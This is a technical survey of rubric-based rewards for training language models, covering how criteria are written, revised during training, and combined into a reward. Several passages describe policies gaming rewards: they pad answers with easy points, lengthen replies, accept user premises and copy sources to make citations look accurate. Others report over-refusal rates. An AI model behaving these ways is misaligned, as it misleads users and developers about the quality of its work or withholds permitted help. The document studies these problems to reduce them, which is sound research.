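The filter treats the stronger model's answers as better in every respect, which is often wrong for length. If the stronger model tends to write long replies, the filter would discard "Stays under 200 words", even though a worried parent might value brevity. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, tests criteria against a ranking of 16 models, so it relies less on a single comparison.

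Another way to make a rubric more demanding is to study the best answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, did this for about 110,000 prompts, with no human writing the criteria. Several models drafted criteria from the prompt, a reference answer and a list of principles, and another step merged the drafts. A model then compared two of the highest-scoring answers and added criteria for whatever made them exceptional. They measured each stage by training a 14-billion-parameter policy and testing it on HealthBench:

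| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One model, written directly | 60.9 |
| Adding reference answers and principles | 63.8 |
| Adding drafts from several models | 65.0 |
| Adding criteria from the best answers | 66.2 |

Reference answers and principles made the largest difference here, but on a second medical test the criteria from the best answers added the most, nearly 4 points. Li and colleagues also rewrote the rubrics for the medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues had used, and the policy's HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1.

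Harder criteria can also go beyond what the user wants. For example, Li and colleagues replace "Is the code correct?" with a check that the code handles an edge case within a certain running time. The harder check tests skill better, but someone who needs a short script for a small file may not care how the code scales.

*Rubricon*, which Handshake AI released in October 2026, puts more effort into finding what a rubric has missed. A model drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It fills some gaps with criteria from the other four drafts and with requirements stated in the prompt. Then the model writes the worst answer it can that still meets every criterion. A reviewer model that hasn't seen the rubric lists the answer's defects, and these become new criteria. The process repeats with an answer meant to be as good as the rubric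 can make it, to find what is still missing. Finally, the method removes criteria that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one, and criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy.

One worked example is a HealthBench message from someone whose friend has eaten peanuts and is struggling to breathe. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight models' answers with each version of the rubric and compared each ranking with the one from the physicians' rubric. The correlation, where 1 would mean identical rankings, started at 0.61, fell to 0.42 when the method added criteria, and rose to 0.93 when it removed some. One of the added criteria had penalized a reply for stating flatly that this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Under the physicians' rubric, that reply scored higher than one that said only that it could be anaphylaxis. The method removed this criterion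 and six others, all seven of which began with "Does not".

The average results are less dramatic. Across four benchmarks, *Rubricon*'s rubrics had a correlation of 0.43 with expert rubrics, compared with 0.39 for Shen and colleagues' method, so even the better method often ranks answers differently from experts. Pooling all five drafts gave about 103 criteria per task, compared with about 32 in the finished rubrics, but lowered the correlation to 0.40. A 9-billion-parameter policy trained with *Rubricon*'s rubrics earned 74% of the available points on unseen HealthBench prompts, compared with 71% when trained with the older method's. Both policies were scored on physicians' criteria, and the gap remained with two other judges. Tkachenko and colleagues still recommend that experts review and edit every rubric.

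### When the prompt is too vague

Sometimes working harder on the criteria doesn't help, because the prompt doesn't determine what a good answer should contain. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, argue that vague prompts lead to vague rubrics. If the prompt is "explain machine learning", a rubric writer can't list everything a good answer might include, and usually falls back on criteria like "is clear and accurate".

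The obvious remedy, having a model make the prompt more specific, can produce bad criteria. One user asked, roughly, what testosterone level is safe for men. A model rewrote this to ask for the upper limit of the normal range "according to the Endocrine Society's 2018 guideline". The criteria then required that exact figure and an explicit mention of the guideline. None of four sample answers met any of the six criteria, so the policy would have learned nothing. In other cases, the model cited documents that didn't exist, and the criteria ended up testing whether the policy refused to answer.

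Their own method starts by having four strong models answer the original prompt, then extracts the main points from the answers. A model picks one or two of these points and writes a realistic scenario that requires them. The testosterone question became a case in which a sports medicine consultant sees an Olympic powerlifter with an unusually high reading. A good answer now had to include ruling out natural causes and checking for outside sources of the hormone. Of the 13 criteria for this version, 10 distinguished among the four sample answers.

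To write the criteria, a model compares a strong model's answer with the policy's own and looks for what the policy left out. The method keeps only prompts on which the policy initially passes 20% to 50% of the time, so that there is something to learn but not too much. The results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult requests, suggest that the rewriting matters a great deal:

| Training of a 32-billion-parameter policy | ArenaHard score |
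|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.0 |
| Rubrics for the original prompts | 68.6 |
| Rubrics for prompts with only the wording improved | 67.1 |
| Rubrics for scenarios not based on main points | 73.6 |
| Full method | 76.5 |

Training with rubrics for the original prompts made the policy slightly worse than no reinforcement learning. The full method also improved scores on legal, moral and narrative reasoning by about 6 points on average, although the policy had trained only on general requests. The policy's score fell by 1.7 points on a test of following exact formatting instructions.

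A policy that trains only on prompts rewritten as complete scenarios gets no practice at asking for missing details, a drawback that these benchmarks may not measure. The parent's message, for example, could be rewritten to describe a 12-kilogram child who has had no wet nappy for ten hours. A rubric could then require the reply to recognize dehydration and send the family to a doctor, but real parents often leave such details out. HealthBench's physicians also disagreed most about asking for missing context, in 30% of cases, so criteria for that skill are especially hard to write.

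Another limitation is that Zhang and colleagues fix the criteria before training begins. The policy may meet a criterion in 40% of its answers at the start and in nearly all of them halfway through. This is one reason some developers revise criteria during training or learn new ones from human preferences.

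## Learning criteria from preferences and revising them during training

People who write rubrics can only include criteria they think of. A doctor writing a rubric for answers to parents' questions might not think to penalize replies that open by praising the question, even if most parents prefer replies that get to the point. Records of which answers people preferred and answers from the model being trained can both reveal a missing criterion like this. The model's answers also show when an existing criterion has stopped being useful.

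### Inferring a rubric from a reward model

A reward model may reflect millions of human preferences, but nobody can read them from its parameters. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, an OpenAI method which searches for a written rubric that leads a judge to the same preferences as the reward model.

For a prompt *x* and two answers, the reward model and the judge each give a probability that the first answer is better. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimizes the average gap between these probabilities:

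$$\min_{\text{rubric}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{reward model}}(y_1 > y_2 \mid x),\; P_{\text{judge}}(y_1 > y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\right]$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the reward model gives the first answer an 80% chance of being better. The divergence is 0 if the judge also gives it 80%, 0.19 if the judge gives it 50%, and 0.83 if the judge gives it 20%.

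ARGO searches for this rubric with reinforcement learning, by repeating four steps:

1. The model in training writes candidate rubrics, including the criteria and a scoring scheme.
2. A fixed judge compares pairs of answers using each rubric. The closer its preferences are to the reward model's, the higher the rubric scores.
3. An update makes rubrics like the high-scoring ones more likely.
4. ARGO reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the model's instructions to reflect what worked.

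Sodhi and colleagues applied this to two reward models, one based on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for the ordinary users put concrete deliverables, such as code or lists, ahead of accuracy, and described them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also included a preference for answers that accept the user's premise. If the parent wrote that the fever was surely just teething, this reward model might score a confident list of teething remedies higher than a reply that questioned the assumption. The experts' rubric put more emphasis on accuracy and on giving exactly what the user asked for. The prompts and answers also differed between the groups, which may explain some of the difference.

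A third reward model, which OpenAI trained on people's comparisons of web pages, gave a higher score to a page with broken buttons because its layout was better. Findings like these make ARGO useful for auditing a reward model, even if nobody trains on the resulting rubric. It is less clear that the rubric would make a good reward. Sodhi and colleagues don't know how reliably deleting an unwanted criterion would improve a policy. ARGO also learns only one rubric per domain, which may be too coarse when prompts vary a lot.

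For the ordinary users, rubrics learned from the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy, compared with about 64% for rubrics learned from the users' original choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices. However, in their main results, accuracy means agreement with the reward model. If it means the same here, the first set of rubrics had an advantage because the reward model supplied both their training labels and the test labels, and the gap doesn't show that they match people's preferences better.

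The rubrics also became simpler during training. In the experts' run, rubrics from the first 200 steps had elaborate caps, such as a maximum overall score of 3 for an answer with an invented citation. Those from the next 400 steps used percentage weights, with 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy. After that, most of the caps and weights disappeared, leaving the judge to combine the criteria. The run's accuracy rose sharply at roughly the points where the style changed. Sodhi and colleagues call the early rules brittle and easy to misapply. But a cap may still be useful in training, because the policy could learn to make up for a serious error by earning points elsewhere, and measuring agreement with a reward model doesn't test for that.

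### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

ARGO never changes its judge, so a good rubric can fail because the judge applies it badly. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which trains both the rubric writer and the judge. One 8-billion-parameter model reads a prompt and writes a rubric for it, and another uses the rubric to choose between two answers. Both receive a reward when the choice matches the recorded preference. The judge receives a further reward for following a format that addresses every criterion.

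The rubric writer and the judge train in alternating phases because, if both learned at once, each would have to adapt to constant changes in the other. First the judge learns, using one saved rubric per prompt, while the writer stays fixed. Then the writer learns while the judge stays fixed. The judge goes first because the writer's reward depends on the judge's choices, and a weak judge would make that reward noisy. Reversing the order lowered the average score on judging tests from 74.8 to 72.4.

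Much of the improvement came before alternating reinforcement learning. The same base model scored 58.9 when only prompted to write rubrics and judge, while an earlier system that learned both tasks by imitating examples scored 70.1. Reinforcement learning added the last 4.7 points.

Rubric-ARM also worked as a reward. A 7-billion-parameter policy improved from an average of 46.8 on tests of chat and instruction following to 55.4 after training with GRPO and Rubric-ARM, compared with 52.3 when a judge called RM-R1 supplied the reward. Writing preferences were harder to learn. On a benchmark of these preferences from outside its training data, Rubric-ARM scored 63.2, the best of the judges Xu and colleagues compared but still far from reliable.

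Rubrics inferred from preferences inherit the raters' biases. Rubric-ARM counts a choice as correct if it matches the label, whatever the reason for the label, so if raters favor a confident tone, a criterion like "gives a decisive answer" will earn a reward. A person can read that criterion and delete it, but reasonable wording can hide a bias. For example, "is thorough" may mostly favor long answers in practice.

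### Why a fixed rubric goes stale

Even a rubric that reflects people's preferences well can become less useful as the policy improves. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, call a criterion saturated when every answer in the group gets full marks on it, so the policy can't learn from it. As more criteria saturate, the rewards get closer together, and GRPO magnifies the remaining differences, including those caused by the judge's mistakes. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes the opposite problem early in training, when a rubric can be so strict that every answer scores badly.

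Training can also produce behavior that nobody foresaw. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a single request, for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before answering. The only criterion was to mention the paper that introduced the technique. Some answers contained Python code, which the rubric did not penalize. A rubric with one criterion is an extreme case, but in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) observe that rubrics generally describe good qualities in more detail than bad ones.

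### Making the rubric harder before training

A developer can delay saturation by starting with a rubric that separates excellent answers from good ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a mathematical argument for concentrating on the best answers. In their model of training, the new policy π multiplies the original probability of each answer by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward:

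$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the original policy, and a smaller β lets training move further from it. Suppose that both true quality and the rubric's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The chance that an answer from the new policy beats one from the original is then

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

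where *q*(*u*) is the true quality of an answer with score *u*. The exponential term gives high-scoring answers far more weight. With β at 0.1, a perfect rubric produces a win rate of about 90%. If the rubric ranks the worse half of answers in exactly the wrong order, the win rate is still about 90%. If it does this to the better half, the win rate falls to about 60%.

To find what distinguishes excellent answers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues collect answers from strong models and score them with a draft rubric. A model compares the top two and revises the rubric to capture the differences. It then rescores all the answers and repeats the process.

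One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added criteria for ordering an urgent scan and for mentioning other nerves that the clot might affect. Only one answer met the new criteria, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on 5,000 medical prompts with each version of the rubrics and compared each trained policy with Qwen3-8B, a stronger, finished version of the same model.

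| How the rubrics were made | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Revised with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1 |
| Revised with one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Revised with four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Revised with four pairs of great answers from varied models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the first column partly measures how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench's criteria come from physicians, so the gain there is better evidence that the policy improved.

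The revised rubrics were still poor at comparing strong answers. Their rankings matched GPT-4.1's on 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, up from 40.3% for the first drafts, with ties counted as errors. In longer runs, policies trained with the revised rubrics also eventually got worse, but much later than those trained with the first drafts.

### Adding criteria as the policy changes

A developer can write new criteria in response to the policy's answers instead of trying to anticipate what it will do. OnlineRubrics, a method from Rezaei and colleagues, starts with a human-written rubric. At each step, it takes eight answers from the current policy and eight from an earlier one, either the original model or the policy from the previous step. A model compares the answers in pairs and writes weighted criteria for any differences the rubric doesn't cover. Merging duplicates leaves about eight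 new criteria, which the judge uses alongside the original ones.

Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way on 1,500 general prompts:

| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubric only | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
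| Plus criteria from comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The fixed rubric seems to have raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points mainly by making the answers longer, since the gain disappears after the length correction. The criteria from comparisons still add 2.4 to 3.5 points after the correction, though this is much less than their uncorrected gain. Comparing answers also worked better than looking at them one at a time.

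The paper also offers a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum of many criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. The gap between the ideal training update, *g*\*, and the actual one, *g*, then has an upper limit:

$$\|g^* - g\|_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2\right]}\; \|w_{\text{missing}}\|_1$$

The square root depends on how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters, and the last term is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding one of them lowers the limit, but only if the new criterion really is part of what makes an answer good, and no person checks that before the judge uses it. The method also requires many comparisons. Three passes through 1,500 prompts, with eight comparisons per prompt each time, add up to 36,000.

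Shao, Asai and colleagues use a similar approach for DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports with citations. A language model writes the initial criteria after a web search, so they can include facts the model might not have learned in training. These criteria stay in place throughout DR Tulu's training. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads DR Tulu's reports and search results and writes one to five more criteria. Some reward useful information missing from the rubric, and others penalize faults such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate.

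To limit the length of the list, the method discards any added criterion on which every report scored the same. It then keeps a fixed number of the remaining criteria, choosing those whose scores vary most. Without the added criteria, average performance on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. In the experiment with the unwanted Python code, new criteria penalized the code and it became less common. However, this selection method can also keep a vague criterion whose scores vary because the judge applies it inconsistently.

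### Replacing only saturated criteria

Tian and colleagues point out that revising a rubric can also remove criteria that still work. Their method, RARE, replaces a criterion only if all eight of the policy's answers get full marks on it, and replaces at most three at a time. In one example, all eight video scripts got full marks for containing everything the user had asked for, so RARE replaced that criterion with one about whether the plot explained its events. A script that left its supernatural events unexplained got zero on the new criterion.

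In a test of RARE, a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained to write video scripts, which were scored on 12 fixed measures. The average score was 72.0 with fixed rubrics, 75.8 with RARE when each new criterion targeted a flaw in the current answers, and 74.0 when the criteria described desirable qualities instead. In a blind comparison of 60 pairs of scripts, most raters preferred the RARE script in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric script in 13.

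An adaptation of DR Tulu's method scored 70.4, below the fixed rubric. This shows that revising a rubric can be worse than leaving it alone, but it doesn't overturn the DR Tulu result, because writing scripts is very different from researching a report.

The skill of the model that writes the new criteria also matters. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a separate method from *EvoRubrics*, tested policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters on medicine, writing and science. When an untrained model of the same size revised the rubrics, the average scores were 53.2 and 59.1, almost the same as the 52.9 and 59.1 for fixed rubrics. Training the policy to write criteria as well as answers, with rewards for criteria that were valid and distinguished between the current answers, raised the scores to 56.3 and 61.1.

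The timing of the rubric writer's training may also matter. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains its rubric writer only after saturation has persisted for some time. This method beat the best fixed-schedule alternative on all eight tasks.

### Comparing scores when the rubric changes

Developers usually watch the average reward to see whether training is working, but this number is misleading when the rubric changes. Suppose replies to the parent average 0.9, and then harder criteria replace two that every reply meets. The average might drop to 0.7 without any reply getting worse. GRPO can still work, because it only compares answers that the judge scored with the same rubric. But a developer who keeps the version of the policy with the highest average reward might choose the wrong one.

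RARE keeps the number of criteria and the maximum points constant, so the reward always runs from 0 to 1. Scores still aren't comparable across revisions of the criteria. Answers that had earned full marks on the old criteria averaged 0.82 on the flaw-based criteria that replaced them.

Developers can instead score saved versions of the policy with a separate, fixed rubric, as Tian and colleagues did with their 12 measures. That rubric has to be hard enough that even the final policy won't meet every criterion, or it will saturate too. It should also differ from the rubrics used in training. Shao, Asai and colleagues found that the models with the highest training reward didn't always do best on outside benchmarks, possibly because they had learned one judge's preferences.

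## Turning judgments into a reward

GRPO needs one number for each answer, whether the rubric stays fixed or changes during training. But a judge may give four separate verdicts on a reply to the parent of the feverish two-year-old. The developer has to decide what form the verdicts take and how to combine them, and both choices affect which replies the policy learns to write.

### Three ways to record a judgment

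The simplest verdict on a criterion is met or not met. Chen and colleagues call criteria judged this way atomic, because they test whether an answer does something, not how well. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) observed in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that models are more accurate when they check for one specific thing, such as an apology, than when they rate an answer against a long policy. But these verdicts lose detail, since a reply that mentions trouble breathing in passing gets the same credit as one that explains how to recognize it.

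A scale from 1 to 10 can record that difference, but the judge has to decide what a 6 means and apply that standard consistently to all sixteen answers in a group. A pairwise comparison avoids this problem.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for a separate verdict on each criterion because these verdicts contain more information than a preference between two answers. A program can use the verdicts to work out which answer scores higher, but a preference doesn't show which criteria either answer met. However, a judge that reads two answers side by side may notice differences that separate verdicts miss, so it remains unclear from this argument which method makes the better reward.

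### Adding up the verdicts

The usual way to combine met/not-met verdicts is a normalized weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c*_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*_j is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria a prompt has.

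The fever rubric's weights are 1.0 for the warning sign, 0.7 for the dose, 0.3 for brevity and 0.9 for avoiding aspirin. Suppose the policy writes four replies:

| Reply | Warning sign | Dose by weight | Under 200 words | Avoids aspirin | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| B | Yes | No | No | Yes | 0.66 | −0.38 |
| C | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.41 | −1.44 |
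| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 1.14 |

The mean reward is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.23. The update makes A and D more likely and B and C less likely. The strongest penalty is for C, which includes no advice on when to get urgent help.

Now suppose the judge gets one of its sixteen verdicts wrong and credits C with a warning sign, perhaps because C tells the parent to "watch for anything unusual". C's reward rises to 0.76, and the advantages become 0.53 for A, −1.31 for B, −0.53 for C and 1.31 for D. B now ranks below C, which omits the essential point, and the update pushes hardest against B, although B and its verdicts have not changed.

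Many rubrics give errors a negative weight instead of rewarding answers for avoiding them. The aspirin criterion would become "Recommends aspirin", with a weight of −0.9. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how to combine verdicts, gives the formula for this case:

$$r = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}\right)$$

The divisor now includes only the positive weights, and clipping raises any negative result to 0. The four replies would score 0.85, 0.50, 0.15 and 1.00. The advantages are exactly the same as before, because the change subtracts 0.9 from every total and then rescales them all equally.

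The two formulas give different advantages only when clipping takes effect. A reply that recommends aspirin but doses it by weight would get −0.10, and one that recommends aspirin and does nothing right would get −0.45. Clipping raises both to 0, so the policy learns nothing from the difference between them.

Negative weights also stop an answer from getting a high reward by doing nothing. An empty reply gets 0.41 from the first formula and 0.15 from the second. *MetaRubric* (2026) does this with positively phrased criteria by subtracting the credit an answer gets just for not making errors, then dividing by the remaining weight.

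The wording of a criterion has to match the sign of its weight, which is easy to get wrong. For example, two pitfalls in Gunjal and colleagues' data both have a weight of −1. The one from their medical data begins "Does not mention the risks", which describes a fault. In the one from their science data, the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, which is a requirement that a good answer meets. Their own reward doesn't use these weights, but a developer who put them into the second formula would penalize a science answer for avoiding the mistake.

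### Leaving the total to the judge

The alternative is to give the judge the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and ask for a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. Their medical rubrics average 7.5 criteria, so scoring a group of 16 answers takes 16 ratings with this method, compared with about 120 verdicts for the formula if the judge checks each criterion separately.

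The judge-made total gave the best results overall, including the relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a science exam. Those gains are over a 1–10 rating with no rubric, so they don't measure how far the judge-made total beat the formula. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as brittle and hard to tune but easier to interpret and control, and they leave the choice to practitioners.

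*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives more direct evidence. It trained 4-billion-parameter policies on medical prompts, changing how verdicts became a reward but keeping the wording of every criterion the same. Another model then scored each policy on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage was the score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness was the score on physicians' consensus criteria that the training didn't use, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly.

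Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Training on the judge's own total gave better results on both measures, with coverage at 34.9 and appropriateness at 36.7, but appropriateness was still much lower than before training.

The likely reason is that, in a sum, points from easy criteria can make up for a missing decision. To test this before any training, the study edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the weighted sum changed. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion penalized it.

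A judge that scores a reply against the whole rubric at once can notice that the reply has made the important part hard to find. But a developer can't see how much each criterion counted, so to learn why a reply scored 6, they have to trust the judge's explanation, if it gives one.

### Ties and saturated criteria

A sum of yes-or-no verdicts can only take a limited number of values, so ties are common. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out that quite different sets of verdicts can get the same reward. Reply B gets 1.9 points for naming a warning sign and avoiding aspirin. A reply that doses by weight, stays brief and avoids aspirin also gets 1.9, so GRPO gives both the same advantage, even though the second reply never says when to get urgent help.

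The proposed remedy uses item response theory, a statistical method for scoring exams. A model reads each criterion and predicts how hard it is to meet and how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. The reward is then an estimate of the answer's quality, based on the verdicts on all the criteria taken together.

A simpler remedy is to use the judge's confidence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, score each criterion by how much more probable the judge makes "yes" than "no":

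$$D = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

They tested this on groups of answers with a known verdict for each criterion, and counted how many groups had their answers ranked in exactly the right order. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, confidence scores ranked 75.3% of groups correctly, compared with 31.4% for met/not-met verdicts. With a 27-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 84.9% and 62.8%. This test penalizes met/not-met verdicts heavily because it counts every tie between unequal answers as an error. The larger judge's verdicts picked a best answer almost as often as its confidence scores did (95.0% versus 96.2%). But GRPO trains on the whole group, so mistakes in ranking the other answers also matter.

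A saturated criterion also produces a tie, because every reply gets the same score on it. Avoiding aspirin has 31% of the total weight in the fever rubric, but it has no effect on the four replies' advantages because all four avoid it. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues argue in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that fixed weights conflate a criterion's importance to people with its current usefulness for training, which can differ. Setting the aspirin weight to zero would change nothing for these four replies, but it would remove the penalty for a later reply that recommended aspirin.

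### Unequal influence from equal weights

Confidence scores cause another problem because judges are more confident about some criteria than others. Suppose a judge gives about +12 to replies under 200 words and −12 to longer ones, but only +2 or −2 for the warning sign, where it has to interpret the text. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's reward gain as the average difference in score between answers that meet it and answers that don't, which here is 24 for brevity and 4 for the warning sign. A criterion's actual influence is its weight times its gain, so brevity counts for 0.3 × 24 = 7.2 and the warning sign for 1.0 × 4 = 4.

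Fan and colleagues tested a fix that normalizes each criterion by shifting and rescaling its scores so that every gain equals 1. They used the true verdicts, which a developer wouldn't normally have, and the smaller judge's rankings still got worse. The share of groups in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, and from 14.9% to 12.4% on a harder set with 16 criteria per prompt.

To explain this, they split the difference between two answers' rewards into three parts:

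$$R_i - R_j = B_{ij} + G_{ij} + E_{ij}$$

*B* reflects how many more criteria one answer meets, *G* comes from the unequal gains, and *E* is noise in the judge's scores. Normalizing removes *G*, but it also divides the noise by the gain, so the criteria on which the judge is least confident would get the noisiest scores. In the fever example, it would divide the warning-sign scores by 4 and the brevity scores by 24, so noise in the warning-sign scores would grow sixfold relative to noise in the brevity scores.

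Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores. For each group, their method finds a typical low score and a typical high score, and moves any score outside that range to the nearer end. This ordered 77.2% of groups correctly with the smaller judge. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter writing policy with GRPO. On the benchmark WritingBench, which scores answers from 10 to 100, the policy's score rose from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 45.8 when the reward used raw scores. They didn't train a policy on plain met/not-met verdicts, so it isn't clear how much the method improves on the simplest option.

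### Vetoes for essential items

Some developers let nothing make up for failing an essential criterion. Yu and colleagues give zero reward to an answer that fails one essential criterion, only partly meets two, or gets stuck repeating itself. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, cancels all other credit when a pitfall is confirmed.

If the warning sign were a veto in the fever rubric, C's reward would fall from 0.41 to 0. The advantages would become 0.66 for A, 0.04 for B, −1.64 for C and 0.93 for D. B would be slightly reinforced even though it never mentions the dose, because C's zero lowers the group's average. The gap between A and D would also shrink from 0.46 to 0.27. With a veto, the model therefore learns mostly about the essential item from this group, and the other criteria count for less.

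A veto also increases the effect of the judge's errors on the reward. If the judge overlooked the warning sign in A, the weighted sum would drop from 0.90 to 0.55, but a veto would reduce A's reward to zero.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tries a milder version called ProRubric. A model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the warning sign and aspirin criteria formed one group, C would get 0.10, because it would lose its credit for avoiding aspirin. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit.

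Grouping the criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. The full method, which rewrites each group as a single description, reached 36.8. For the prompt "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the weighted sum wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric policy wrote 5,300 and met both. Length alone doesn't explain the difference in appropriateness, since a version of the weighted sum that produced 42% shorter answers reached only 27.1.

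Strictness doesn't seem to explain the improvement, since a version that gave each group partial credit reached 36.3, about the same as the full method. Putting all the criteria in one group did no better on appropriateness, and it gave every answer the same reward in about two thirds of the sets, so the policy learned nothing from those sets. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that requires broad coverage, the weighted sum scored slightly higher than ProRubric, 62.9 against 61.1. Vetoes and groups make more sense for triage, where one wrong decision can ruin the answer, than for a literature survey.

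*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses the related problem that some criteria matter only if an answer meets others. Advice to dose by weight is of little use if the medicine is aspirin. The method builds a graph of these dependencies for each prompt and adjusts the scores before adding them. Randomly masking criteria during training is another way to make easy points less reliable.

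### Leaving checkable criteria to code

As with the figures in the bank's memo, a program can check "Stays under 200 words", which saves a judgment for every answer.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) automatically generates a rubric and small programs that check strict requirements, using only the prompt. The reward combines the rubric score, the programs' results and an overall rating. Training with this reward raised a 30-billion-parameter policy's average score on the paper's benchmarks from 60.7 to 65.4. Other developers used structured rubrics to train Rubicon-Preview from the same model. It improved on several tests of open-ended writing but got worse at following precise instructions. That fits the idea that judges reward this skill unreliably and that code checks help protect it, but the two projects also made their rubrics differently, so the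 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks.

### Fitting weights to a ranking

Gunjal and colleagues chose their weights by hand. OpenAI had already tried fitting weights to examples in 2024, in a method called Rule-Based Rewards. Mu and colleagues wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests briefly and politely without refusing harmless ones. They divided the company's policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether an answer contains a short apology or criticizes the user. A judge estimated the probability φ that each proposition was true, and the total reward added these to the score from an ordinary reward model:

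$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{reward model}} + \sum_i w_i \varphi_i$$

To find the weights, they had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer containing the forbidden content. The policy's rules determined the right order, and the fitting process minimized this loss for each pair:

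$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

The loss is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. If a polite refusal scores 2.0 and a judgmental one scores 1.5, the loss is 0.5. Fitting can reduce this loss by increasing the penalty for judgmental language. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

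In a human evaluation, the model trained with Rule-Based Rewards avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and answered 97.0% of acceptable requests. A model that learned safety from human ratings produced no unsafe content, but it answered only 84.7% of acceptable requests. On a score that combines safety and willingness to answer, Rule-Based Rewards got 97.1 and human ratings got 91.7. A model trained without safety data scored 95.8, only 1.3 points below Rule-Based Rewards.

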